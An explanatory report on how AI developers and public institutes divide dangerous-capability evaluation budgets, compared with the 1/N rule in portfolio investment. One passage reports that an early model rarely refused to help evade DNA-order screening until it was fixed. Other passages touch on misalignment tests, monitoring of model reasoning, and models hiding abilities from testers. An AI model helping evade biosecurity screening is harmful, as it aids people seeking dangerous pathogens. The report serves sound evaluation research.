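# Equal splitting of safety evaluation budgets across dangerous-capability benchmarks

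## What is a safety evaluation budget, and what does an equal split of it mean?

AI developers and public institutes test new models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a company's network without help or guiding an untrained person through the laboratory work of making a virus. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. A safety evaluation budget is the computing power, expert hours and days before release that an organisation has for testing one model. The budget is too small to cover everything worth checking, so a planner has to divide it.

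The simplest way to divide a budget among N options is to give each one 1/N of the total. Investors call this the 1/N rule, and it has proved hard to beat in choosing a portfolio when returns are hard to predict, there are many options and there is little past data. Most of these conditions seem to hold for a planner with a new model and a long list of tests. No published study appears to have tried the 1/N rule on a safety evaluation budget, so any verdict has to rest on theory, related measurement problems and what evaluators have published about their own tests.

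### From a test result to a decision

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. A model that can break into a server on its own does much of an attacker's job, while one that explains uranium enrichment still leaves the actor without centrifuges. Testers therefore sort their work by domain, a broad area of danger such as biology or cyberattack. Each domain usually has several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A run is one attempt by a model at one task.

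Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual evaluation process in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to complete those tasks. If it can, they trigger some action, such as holding back the release until they have dealt with the risk.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's early tests of its Astra model did not settle whether the model had crossed that threshold, but the results were strong enough that the company could not rule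 it out. It scaled up the testing of its safeguards for that reason alone. Evaluators therefore spend much of their budget on trying to rule capabilities out, which is what tests do worst.

Success is easy to interpret because it shows that a model can do at least what the test required. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that examines the most advanced models. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to compromise on its own, and the institute did not deliberately build in a way to break in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

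An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, but this is weaker evidence about what it can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompting. Tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but they can't show that it has no more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from that year. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, training or more compute, and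 when it is done poorly, the results look the same as if the model lacked the ability.

This problem has a partial answer when the concern is misuse by people. Evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could do, and they often start with an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but doubt that current evaluations meet its conditions. They also point out that evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. The argument does not help with a model acting on its own, since the model may use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

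### What the tests cost

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, describes tests that take very different amounts of effort. Developers can compare a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks within days. If the new model comes near a threshold, they test it for the specific skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish, sometimes with human participants, and the Forum doubts that it is feasible to repeat them for every model.

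Automated tests cost far more to build than to run. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs that developers use as a rough sign of how well a model works by itself, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper agent testing. That is roughly a dollar per task. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost about $0.4 million to create, and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology set, cost $2.9 million. Once models outscore the experts, a benchmark can no longer clearly rule out a dangerous capability, and METR observes that this now tends to happen within months.

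In a long agent task, the model works alone for hours with tools towards a single goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a median solution of the Zero Energy range took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The price also depends heavily on which model is tested. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

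Studies of how much a model helps novices are among the most expensive evaluations. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants had to work out how to do tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. According to METR, the study cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year.

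Even that sum left much uncertain. The ratio between the two success rates could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than two and a half. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The finding also does not extend to other kinds of biological work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

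### Why money cannot fix everything

Compute, expert hours and calendar time convert badly into one another, so a planner cannot simply price them all and divide a single sum. With more money, a planner can run attempts in parallel but cannot shorten any of them. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. At the median length, its twelve runs would have taken more than a week one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. If the range had not already existed, no amount of money would have been enough to build it in four days.

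Expert time is also scarce. METR says the main barrier to more trials like Active Site's is talent, especially people who can organise a complicated study, ahead of cost. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff, says such studies can take months to plan and run. But METR says developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the novice trial.

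According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, tests that draw out a model's real ability are becoming longer and more expensive, some needing hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them.

A planner can sometimes use a little more of one budget to save another. For example, a specialist who builds better tools for the model may get a success in ten runs that would otherwise have taken a thousand. But on the whole the three budgets are separate, and whichever runs out first sets the limit. Creating a test also takes different resources from repeating it. By the week before release, the set of benchmarks is fixed, so the planner is mostly dividing runs and the hours of the people who prepare and read them.

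### Equal in what?

Pilditch notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that evaluations often test every item in a benchmark the same number of times, even after the estimates are precise. An equal split across benchmarks, however, has no single meaning until the planner picks a unit to measure the budget in.

In AISI's comparison of downloadable and closed models, whether the budget was split equally depends on whether it is counted in runs or tokens. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each model also generally had ten runs on a cyber range called The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The short tasks received 350 runs and the range ten, a ratio of 35 to one. But the token limits total 875 million for the short tasks and one billion for the range, which is close to an equal split.

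Suppose a planner has about $16,900 for two tests in different domains, a short automated task that costs $1 a run and a cyber range that costs $168 a run. Suppose also that the model has a dangerous ability in each domain but shows it in only one run out of 1,000 on the automated task and one out of 50 on the range. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The planner could treat the two tests equally in at least three ways.

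| What is equal | Runs, automated task | Runs, cyber range | Chance of revealing the danger, automated task | Chance of revealing the danger, cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 10% | 87% |
| Money | 8,450 | 50 | over 99% | 64% |
| Assurance | 1,780 | 90 | 83% | 84% |

With equal runs, nearly all the money goes to the range, and the automated task is close to useless. With equal money, the planner is almost certain to discover one danger but has not much better than an even chance of discovering the other. Equal assurance means dividing the budget so that testing has the same chance of revealing an existing danger in each domain, whatever that costs. This sounds like what a safety planner would want, but it requires knowing roughly how often each danger would appear in testing, which is a large part of what the tests are meant to find out.

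Splitting the budget into equal expert hours would give a fourth division, largely unrelated to the other three. If each test got one specialist for a week, the specialist on the automated task might run out of useful work while the one on the range was still reading logs of attempts that each lasted 15 hours. The same allowance would not be enough to start a novice trial.

### Three thousand runs

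A simple example leaves out most of these complications. Suppose a planner has 3,000 runs to use on a new model, every run costs the same, and there are 30 benchmarks across six domains. An equal split by domain gives each domain 500 runs, while an equal split by benchmark gives each benchmark 100.

Splitting equally by domain and splitting equally by benchmark give the same division only if every domain has exactly five benchmarks. If cyberattack has ten benchmarks and nuclear weapons has two, the split by benchmark gives cyberattack 1,000 runs and nuclear weapons 200. So even when all runs are identical, the planner has to decide whether the N in 1/N counts domains or benchmarks.

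Now suppose that every run fails. How much has the planner learned? The chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high success rate would make an unbroken row of failures very unlikely, so the planner can look for the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Under this approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate after n runs with no success is about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The bound is 0.6% for a domain with 500 failed runs and 3% for a single benchmark with 100. For the ten runs that a model gets on a long cyber range, the exact formula gives 26%, so ten straight failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four.

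Whether a 3% success rate is reassuring depends on what the attacker loses with each failed attempt. At $168 an attempt, 3% means one break-in for every $5,600 spent, on average, if the failures go unnoticed. At 0.6%, it means one for every $28,000. Neither amount would deter a serious criminal group. The same percentages would be much more reassuring in a domain where each failure uses up rare materials or months of laboratory work.

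The bound also applies only to the average over the tasks in the benchmark. If the 100 runs are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the model could still have a 45% chance of solving any particular task, since it would then fail five times in a row one time in 20. The bound is weaker still for similar tasks outside the benchmark. If a model tends to solve a task either every time or never, repeated attempts add almost no information, so the planner effectively has 20 observations and the bound is about 14%.

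A benchmark score holds only for the elicitation that the testers used. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows. Repeating the benchmark with the same tools would have made that estimate more precise, but the testers needed different tools to find the rate that mattered to an attacker, which was 71% or more.

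## How do developers and public institutes divide evaluation effort now?

No developer or public institute appears to publish how it divides its evaluation effort among dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish frameworks that name the dangers they watch for, and with each major model they release a system card, a report on how they tested it. Readers can work out from these documents which domains get tests and roughly how many, but not what the tests cost. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's AI law, revealed more when it hired outside evaluators, because it had to set a budget for each risk.

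None of these organisations appears to follow the 1/N rule on purpose. Some of the differences between domains are explained by how severe the organisations judge each risk to be. The rest seem to depend on how close a model is to a threshold, which tests can still distinguish between strong models, and who happens to have suitable data or staff.

### Which dangers get a share at all

A developer's choice of which dangers to track is its most drastic allocation decision, because any danger it leaves out gets no evaluation effort. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the research that produces better models). Each category has a High threshold and a higher Critical threshold.

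Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a framework with a longer list that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's tracked categories. The framework also includes what Google calls an exploratory approach to misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

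Anthropic groups its tests another way. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the company's latest system card in order. The card covers biological threats, autonomy and alignment under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, cyber in a separate chapter, and malicious influence campaigns among the tests of agents. Risks outside the policy do not necessarily get less attention. When Anthropic released the previous version in September 2026, it put extra safeguards on the general-access model for both biology and cybersecurity.

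OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company puts biology first within its biological and chemical category because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, and that it uses the biology results to rate the whole category. None of the category's ten evaluations is about chemical weapons. This is the clearest case of a developer weighting its tests by judged risk, but severity alone doesn't justify leaving chemical weapons out. If biology could do ten times as much harm, a planner might give chemistry a tenth of the effort. Giving it no benchmark makes sense only if a model that is weak at biology is sure to be weak at chemistry too, and biology tests cannot check that.

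Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". The phrase seems to be more about safeguards than about how many evaluation runs each domain should get, because the company goes on to discuss which threats need the strictest governance and mitigation.

### What sets off more testing

Anthropic's approach depends partly on whether a new model is its most capable yet. Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 advanced its capability frontier when it introduced the model. For weaker models, the company can rely on comparisons with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model does not advance the frontier, then reports its level of risk in several areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5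 posed very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying alignment properties.

Comparing models saves effort, but it could miss a model that is weaker overall and better at one dangerous task. Something similar happened with GPT-6 Astra, which is far stronger at cyberattack than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 61.6% on one outside biology benchmark where Sol had scored 67.6%. On a test of choosing which protein will bind to a target, Astra scored zero and Sol 7.6%. A planner who knew only that Sol was older and weaker would have guessed both results wrong.

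Google uses a series of trigger points. Its *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* defines a Critical Capability Level as one where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels below some of these. A model that reaches a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. Google also sets alert thresholds as an early warning. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the model reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level.

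Early results can quickly change OpenAI's evaluation plans. The internal tests that caused alarm about Astra's cyber ability took only a few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

A model's purpose also affects how developers divide evaluation effort. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model built for biological research, has eight biology evaluations and one heading each for cybersecurity and self-improvement. An equal split would have put two thirds of the effort into those last two areas, where a biology model is less likely to surpass all earlier models.

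### Counting OpenAI's tests

OpenAI describes its tests in enough detail for a rough count, shown here for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The task counts exclude two biology evaluations that OpenAI is retiring, evaluations that consist of one long problem, and evaluations for which OpenAI doesn't give a number.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 10, of which 2 are retiring | 6 | 5 |
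| Questions or tasks | 646 in four evaluations | 1,377 in five | 125 in three |
| Outside tester | SecureBio | Irregular | None listed |

Biology has almost half of OpenAI's 21 evaluations, and moving three of them to cybersecurity and self-improvement would make the split equal. Cybersecurity has twice as many tasks as biology and 11 times as many as self-improvement. OpenAI's split therefore looks fairly close to equal when counted by evaluations, but far from equal when counted by tasks.

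Neither count measures spending. One of the biology evaluations is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions. The six cyber evaluations leave out what was probably some of the most expensive work, in which OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not give Astra any ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, with help from up to 64 copies of itself. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

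These few attacks probably influenced OpenAI's decision more than hundreds of benchmark tasks did. The Critical threshold concerns well-defended real systems, and Astra had already scored 100% on one of the public cyber benchmarks at the lowest effort setting. In tests by Irregular, the outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had paid only for Irregular's tests, its case for the Critical rating would have been weaker.

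The number of tests in a domain also depends on how quickly old ones stop being useful. In December 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* had three in-house cyber evaluations and four for self-improvement. Nine months later, there were six for cyber and five for self-improvement, and only one of the original four self-improvement tests remained, in revised form. OpenAI had also retired its two main tests for High cyber ability because models had become too good at them. New tests in a domain may therefore reflect rising danger or just the need to replace old benchmarks.

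In biology, the supply of data also seems to affect where evaluation effort goes. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests of biological design with three new ones, all based on laboratory results that outside scientists had not yet published. One uses a company's measurements of 411 mutations in a human protein, and another uses an academic's data on how three bat coronaviruses enter cells. Unpublished data are useful because a model cannot have memorised them. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a further test from November, for which OpenAI collected 21 private experimental results from seven academics. A domain whose researchers have unpublished results to share can gain benchmarks faster than one whose researchers have none, regardless of which domain poses the greater risk.

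OpenAI seems to run some of its older biology tests largely out of habit. Astra exceeded the company's threshold on three of the four tests for High ability, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be too easy to be useful and is considering dropping them. Those two tests still let readers compare successive models and are cheap to run, but they are unlikely to change the rating.

OpenAI also has a substitute for elicitation in these tests that takes almost no effort. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its score, so OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on what the model knows. On the 60 multiple-choice questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. However, the method can make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse many of the requests relevant to Critical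 ability, so for those tests it also ran a version without that training.

Self-improvement had the fewest evaluations in September, with five, and Astra fell short of the High threshold in that category. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI concluded that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model it had released to reach High in self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The number of tests in September was therefore a poor guide to which category would cross a threshold next, though five tests were not necessarily too few, since OpenAI did notice the change.

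In all three categories, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that inform each threshold decision from what the company calls additional informational assessments. The biology section runs from page 7 to page 22, according to Turner, and includes several tests that OpenAI describes as exploratory. A page count would therefore include biology work that has little bearing on whether the model is safe to release.

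Developers also have to divide effort between dangerous-capability tests and other safety work. To look for misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, about 25 times the total number of questions and tasks in the table. It also tested how well the model resisted people trying to get around its safeguards. OpenAI does not explain in its account of the results how the planners weighed any of this work against running another biology test.

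### Days, machines and people

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gives an unusually full timeline of its work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It says it got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The testers had 18 days in total but only a week with the versions that OpenAI was preparing to launch.

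SecureBio's most important finding was that, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused to help evade the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. So even an evaluation budget set aside for biology pays for testing safeguards as well as measuring what a model can do.

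AISI studied how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but it could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, which usually take the longest. OpenAI reports AISI's warning that limited time had reduced the depth of the analysis. A planner who promised each type of test an equal share might end up with the same gap, because only short tests can fit into whatever time is left.

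AISI's 2025 research agenda lists the institute's priorities, which include cyber misuse, dual-use science (including chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems and human influence, but it doesn't give the size of each team. AISI's effort is easiest to see in cyber, where it spent five months building a single range.

Disclosures about computing power are just as incomplete. One of OpenAI's self-improvement tests gives the model five hours on one high-end chip to improve a smaller model, and repeats this for 12 combinations of model and goal, so a full pass takes up to 60 chip-hours. The original test allowed ten hours per attempt, so OpenAI at least halved the computation but gave up some chance of seeing what the model could do with more time.

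OpenAI reports how many experts it used but not how many hours they worked. It had 19 scientists with doctorates set the human standard for one biology test and 12 for another, and it surveyed 14 outside experts to help choose the thresholds for its newest tests. Most of this work is done once and reused for many models. If a planner charged all of it to the first model, biology would look very expensive in that round and cheap afterwards.

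### What Europe pays for each risk

In 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they are following the law. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to give their evaluation teams adequate time, staff and computing power. The code does not specify how to divide these resources among the four risks, so a signatory could spend ten times as much on one as on another.

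The AI Office had to be more specific when it sought contractors to help it assess models itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reported that the tender was worth €9,080,000 and had six lots. Five of them cover one type of risk each. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here*, a LessWrong post, lists the amounts for those five, which leaves €1.08 million for the sixth.

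| Risk | Sum | Share of the five lots |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | €1.8 million | 22.5% |
| Cyber offence | €2.0 million | 25% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 22.5% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 15% |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | 15% |

This split is close to equal. The AI Office could make every lot equal, at €1.6 million each, by moving €0.8 million, a tenth of the money. The largest lot is only two thirds bigger than the smallest.

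These sums are unlikely to be proportional to judged risk, because that would mean weapons capable of mass killing deserve only one and a half times as much attention as manipulation. The sums are probably similar because each lot has to pay for much the same things. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the five lots share similar tasks, starting with a series of workshops to model the risk. A contractor has to hire specialists, run the workshops and develop tests before it can learn anything about a model, and these costs do not shrink much when the danger is smaller. The AI Office may then have added money for the risks that worried it most or for those that cost more to test, and the sums are consistent with either.

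None of the lots is large compared with the price of the tests. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would lead the work on the first lot. Its group has to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models for €1.8 million, roughly what the single trial of novices in a virus laboratory cost.

Staff expertise does not explain the split very well either. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes a Commission vice-president as saying that the office has more than 40 people in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If the office used contractors to fill gaps in its expertise, it would presumably have spent least on cyber, but cyber got the largest lot. The comparison is loose because the staff figures are more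 recent than the tender, and the office may have hired its cyber specialists in between. An organisation with experts in a field may also want to buy more work in it, because those experts can write the specification and judge the results.

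## Why is equal weighting hard to beat in investment?

Investors face a choice much like the evaluation planner's, but they have decades of price records to test it on. They must divide money among N assets without knowing which will do best, and past returns are an imperfect guide. Since the 1970s, researchers have repeatedly found that many methods that use past returns do worse than an equal split, which ignores them, even though a method that used them well should do better.

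### The best portfolio on paper

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed judging a portfolio by its expected return and by how much that return varies. Mean-variance optimisation means choosing the weights (the share of money in each asset) that give the best trade-off between the two. The trade-off depends on how assets move together as well as on each asset alone, because gains on one can offset losses on another.

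The inputs are a list μ of the return that the investor expects from each asset, above what a safe deposit pays, and a table Σ of variances and covariances, which records how much each asset varies and how closely each pair moves together. If x is the list of amounts invested, the investor chooses x to maximise

x′μ − (γ/2) x′Σx.

The first term is the portfolio's expected return. The second is a penalty for its variance, and γ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The solution is x = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ. Cautious and bold investors therefore hold risky assets in the same proportions and differ only in how much they keep in the safe deposit.

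Those proportions give the highest Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. An asset that beats the safe rate by an average of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 20%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

Nobody knows μ or Σ, so the investor has to estimate them from a limited record. For 25 assets, that means estimating 350 numbers (25 means, 25 variances and 300 covariances). The gap between a true value and its estimate is called estimation error. The 1/N rule uses none of these numbers, so it has no estimation error. But even with unlimited data, it won't give the best portfolio unless equal weights happen to be optimal.

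### Fourteen models against an equal split

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising models with the 1/N rule on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the models was consistently better than the rule.

An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), describes the experiment step by step. For each month, the researchers estimated means and covariances from the previous 120 months of returns, worked out each model's weights, and recorded what those weights earned in the following month. They therefore judged each model only on returns they had not used to set its weights.

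The simplest model uses past averages in Markowitz's formula as if they were the true values. Most of the others are designed to limit the effect of estimation error. Some pull extreme estimates towards a common average, and some minimise variance without using expected returns. Others exclude short positions (negative weights), in which an investor borrows an asset and sells it in the hope that its price will fall.

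The researchers measured the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio) and turnover (how much trading the model requires). The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the draft. The hindsight column shows what the best fixed weights would have achieved if the investor had known the whole record in advance.

| Dataset | Assets | 1/N | Best with hindsight | Plain optimiser | Plain optimiser, no short positions | Lowest variance, no short positions |
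|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 11 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| US industries | 11 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Country indexes | 9 | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Three broad US portfolios | 3 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| US shares by size and value, plus the market | 21 | 0.16 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus three more factor portfolios | 24 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

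The best portfolio in hindsight had more than twice the Sharpe ratio of 1/N on three of the six datasets, so there was much room for improvement. The plain optimiser still did worse than 1/N on all six, though only slightly worse on the dataset with three assets.

The more sophisticated models did better, but not reliably. The draft gives Sharpe ratios for 12 models on six datasets, or 72 comparisons with 1/N. The optimising models beat 1/N in six comparisons and lost to it in more than 25, counting only statistically significant differences. All six wins came on the last two datasets in the table, and no model won on both.

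Optimisers performed much closer to 1/N when they could not take short positions. Across the six datasets, the plain optimiser's average Sharpe ratio was 0.02 with short positions and 0.13 without, against 0.17 for 1/N. The lowest-variance model without short positions averaged 0.19, but it beat the 1/N average only because of the last dataset. The results without short positions are more relevant to an evaluation planner, who cannot assign a benchmark a negative number of runs.

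DeMiguel and colleagues propose the 1/N rule as a benchmark that any cleverer method should have to beat, not as a strategy they recommend to investors.

### What a one-point mistake can do

On the industry dataset, the plain optimiser's weights ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to +970,000 per cent. DeMiguel and colleagues explain how this can happen using two identical assets. Each has a true mean return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. In the example, the investor estimates everything correctly except the first asset's mean, which they estimate at 9%.

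When two assets are equally volatile, Markowitz's formula makes each asset's weight proportional to its own mean return minus the correlation times the other's mean return. That gives 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91 for the second. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. The weights are this large because, on these estimates, buying the first asset and selling the second earns the difference in return while nearly all the risk cancels out, but the true mean returns are equal.

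A one-point error is not unusual. With ten years of returns, the standard error is about 6.3 percentage points for either asset's mean return and 0.9 points for the difference between the two means.

The mistake lowers the true Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to 0.31. This is a smaller drop than the extreme weights might suggest, because the two positions offset each other. But the investor is also relying on the correlation estimate being right. If the true correlation is 0.95 instead of 0.99, the same weights have a Sharpe ratio of only 0.19, while an equal split still has 0.40.

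Banning short positions almost removes the problem in this case. At worst, the optimiser puts all the money into the first asset, which also has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40. The draft shows that, in general, the ban has the same effect as raising the estimated returns of the assets that the formula would otherwise sell short. This correction is crude, but it acts on the estimates that do the most harm.

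### How much data would be enough?

With enough data, an optimiser must eventually beat 1/N, unless 1/N is already the best portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues worked out how much data this takes. Their simplest case assumes that the investor knows the covariance matrix Σ and estimates only the means, from M months of returns.

Call the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio S*. An investor who knew the true means would get a value of S*²/(2γ) from the objective above. An investor who uses estimated means gets less, on average:

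(S*² − N/M)/(2γ).

The term N/M is the loss due to estimation error. The errors in the N estimated means have covariance Σ/M, and the formula weights them by Σ⁻¹, so each mean adds 1/M to the loss.

The equal portfolio involves no estimates of the individual means, but its ceiling is lower. If its true Sharpe ratio is S_ew, and the investor puts the right total amount into it, its value is S_ew²/(2γ). The optimiser wins when S*² − N/M is greater than S_ew², so the two methods break even at

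M* = N/(S*² − S_ew²).

The numerator is the number of means to estimate, and the denominator is the potential gain from estimating them perfectly.

DeMiguel and colleagues matched one pair of monthly Sharpe ratios to the US stock market, 0.15 for the best portfolio and 0.12 for the equally weighted one. With 25 assets, M* is then 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months (257 years). If the ratios are 0.40 and 0.20, closer to the US sector data, M* is 25/(0.16 − 0.04), or about 208 months (a little over 17 years). Some investors have that much data, but they usually estimate from five or ten years of it.

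The formula favours the optimiser because it assumes the investor knows the covariances, Σ, which no investor does. With 50 assets and the higher pair of ratios, it gives 417 months, while the draft's fuller calculation, which treats the covariances as unknown too, gives about 600. The formula also favours 1/N in assuming that the investor divides money perfectly between the equal portfolio and the safe deposit, since that division also takes some knowledge of returns.

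### Gigerenzer's three conditions

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies rules of thumb, made the result famous outside finance. In *Why Heuristics Work* (2008), he recounts that Markowitz himself used the 1/N rule for his retirement savings. He argues that complex models overfit, meaning they match past data closely, including its random noise, and then predict the future badly. The 1/N rule cannot overfit because it estimates nothing from past data.

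Gigerenzer does not think that 1/N is better in general. Its advantage grows with three features of the problem:

- high predictive uncertainty, which is how poorly the available information foretells the outcome
- a large number of options
- a small learning sample, meaning few past data to estimate from

All three relate to the break-even formula. The number of options is N, and the learning sample is the M that an investor compares with M*. Predictive uncertainty is reflected in the Sharpe ratios, which are low when noise is large relative to the differences in return. Halving both ratios, from 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.10, quadruples the data needed from 208 months to 833.

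The formula also depends on how far the equal portfolio falls short of the best one, which is not on Gigerenzer's list. DeMiguel and colleagues include this among the conditions under which 1/N loses. In one of their simulations, each asset apart from the market index had far more asset-specific noise than real US assets do. The best portfolio was the index alone, but with ten assets the 1/N rule put only a tenth of the money in it. The plain optimiser needed 360 months of data to match 1/N, but the lowest-variance model without short positions was well ahead after 120, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.14 against 0.08. So even with a small learning sample, 1/N can lose badly if one option is much better than the rest and the data show it.

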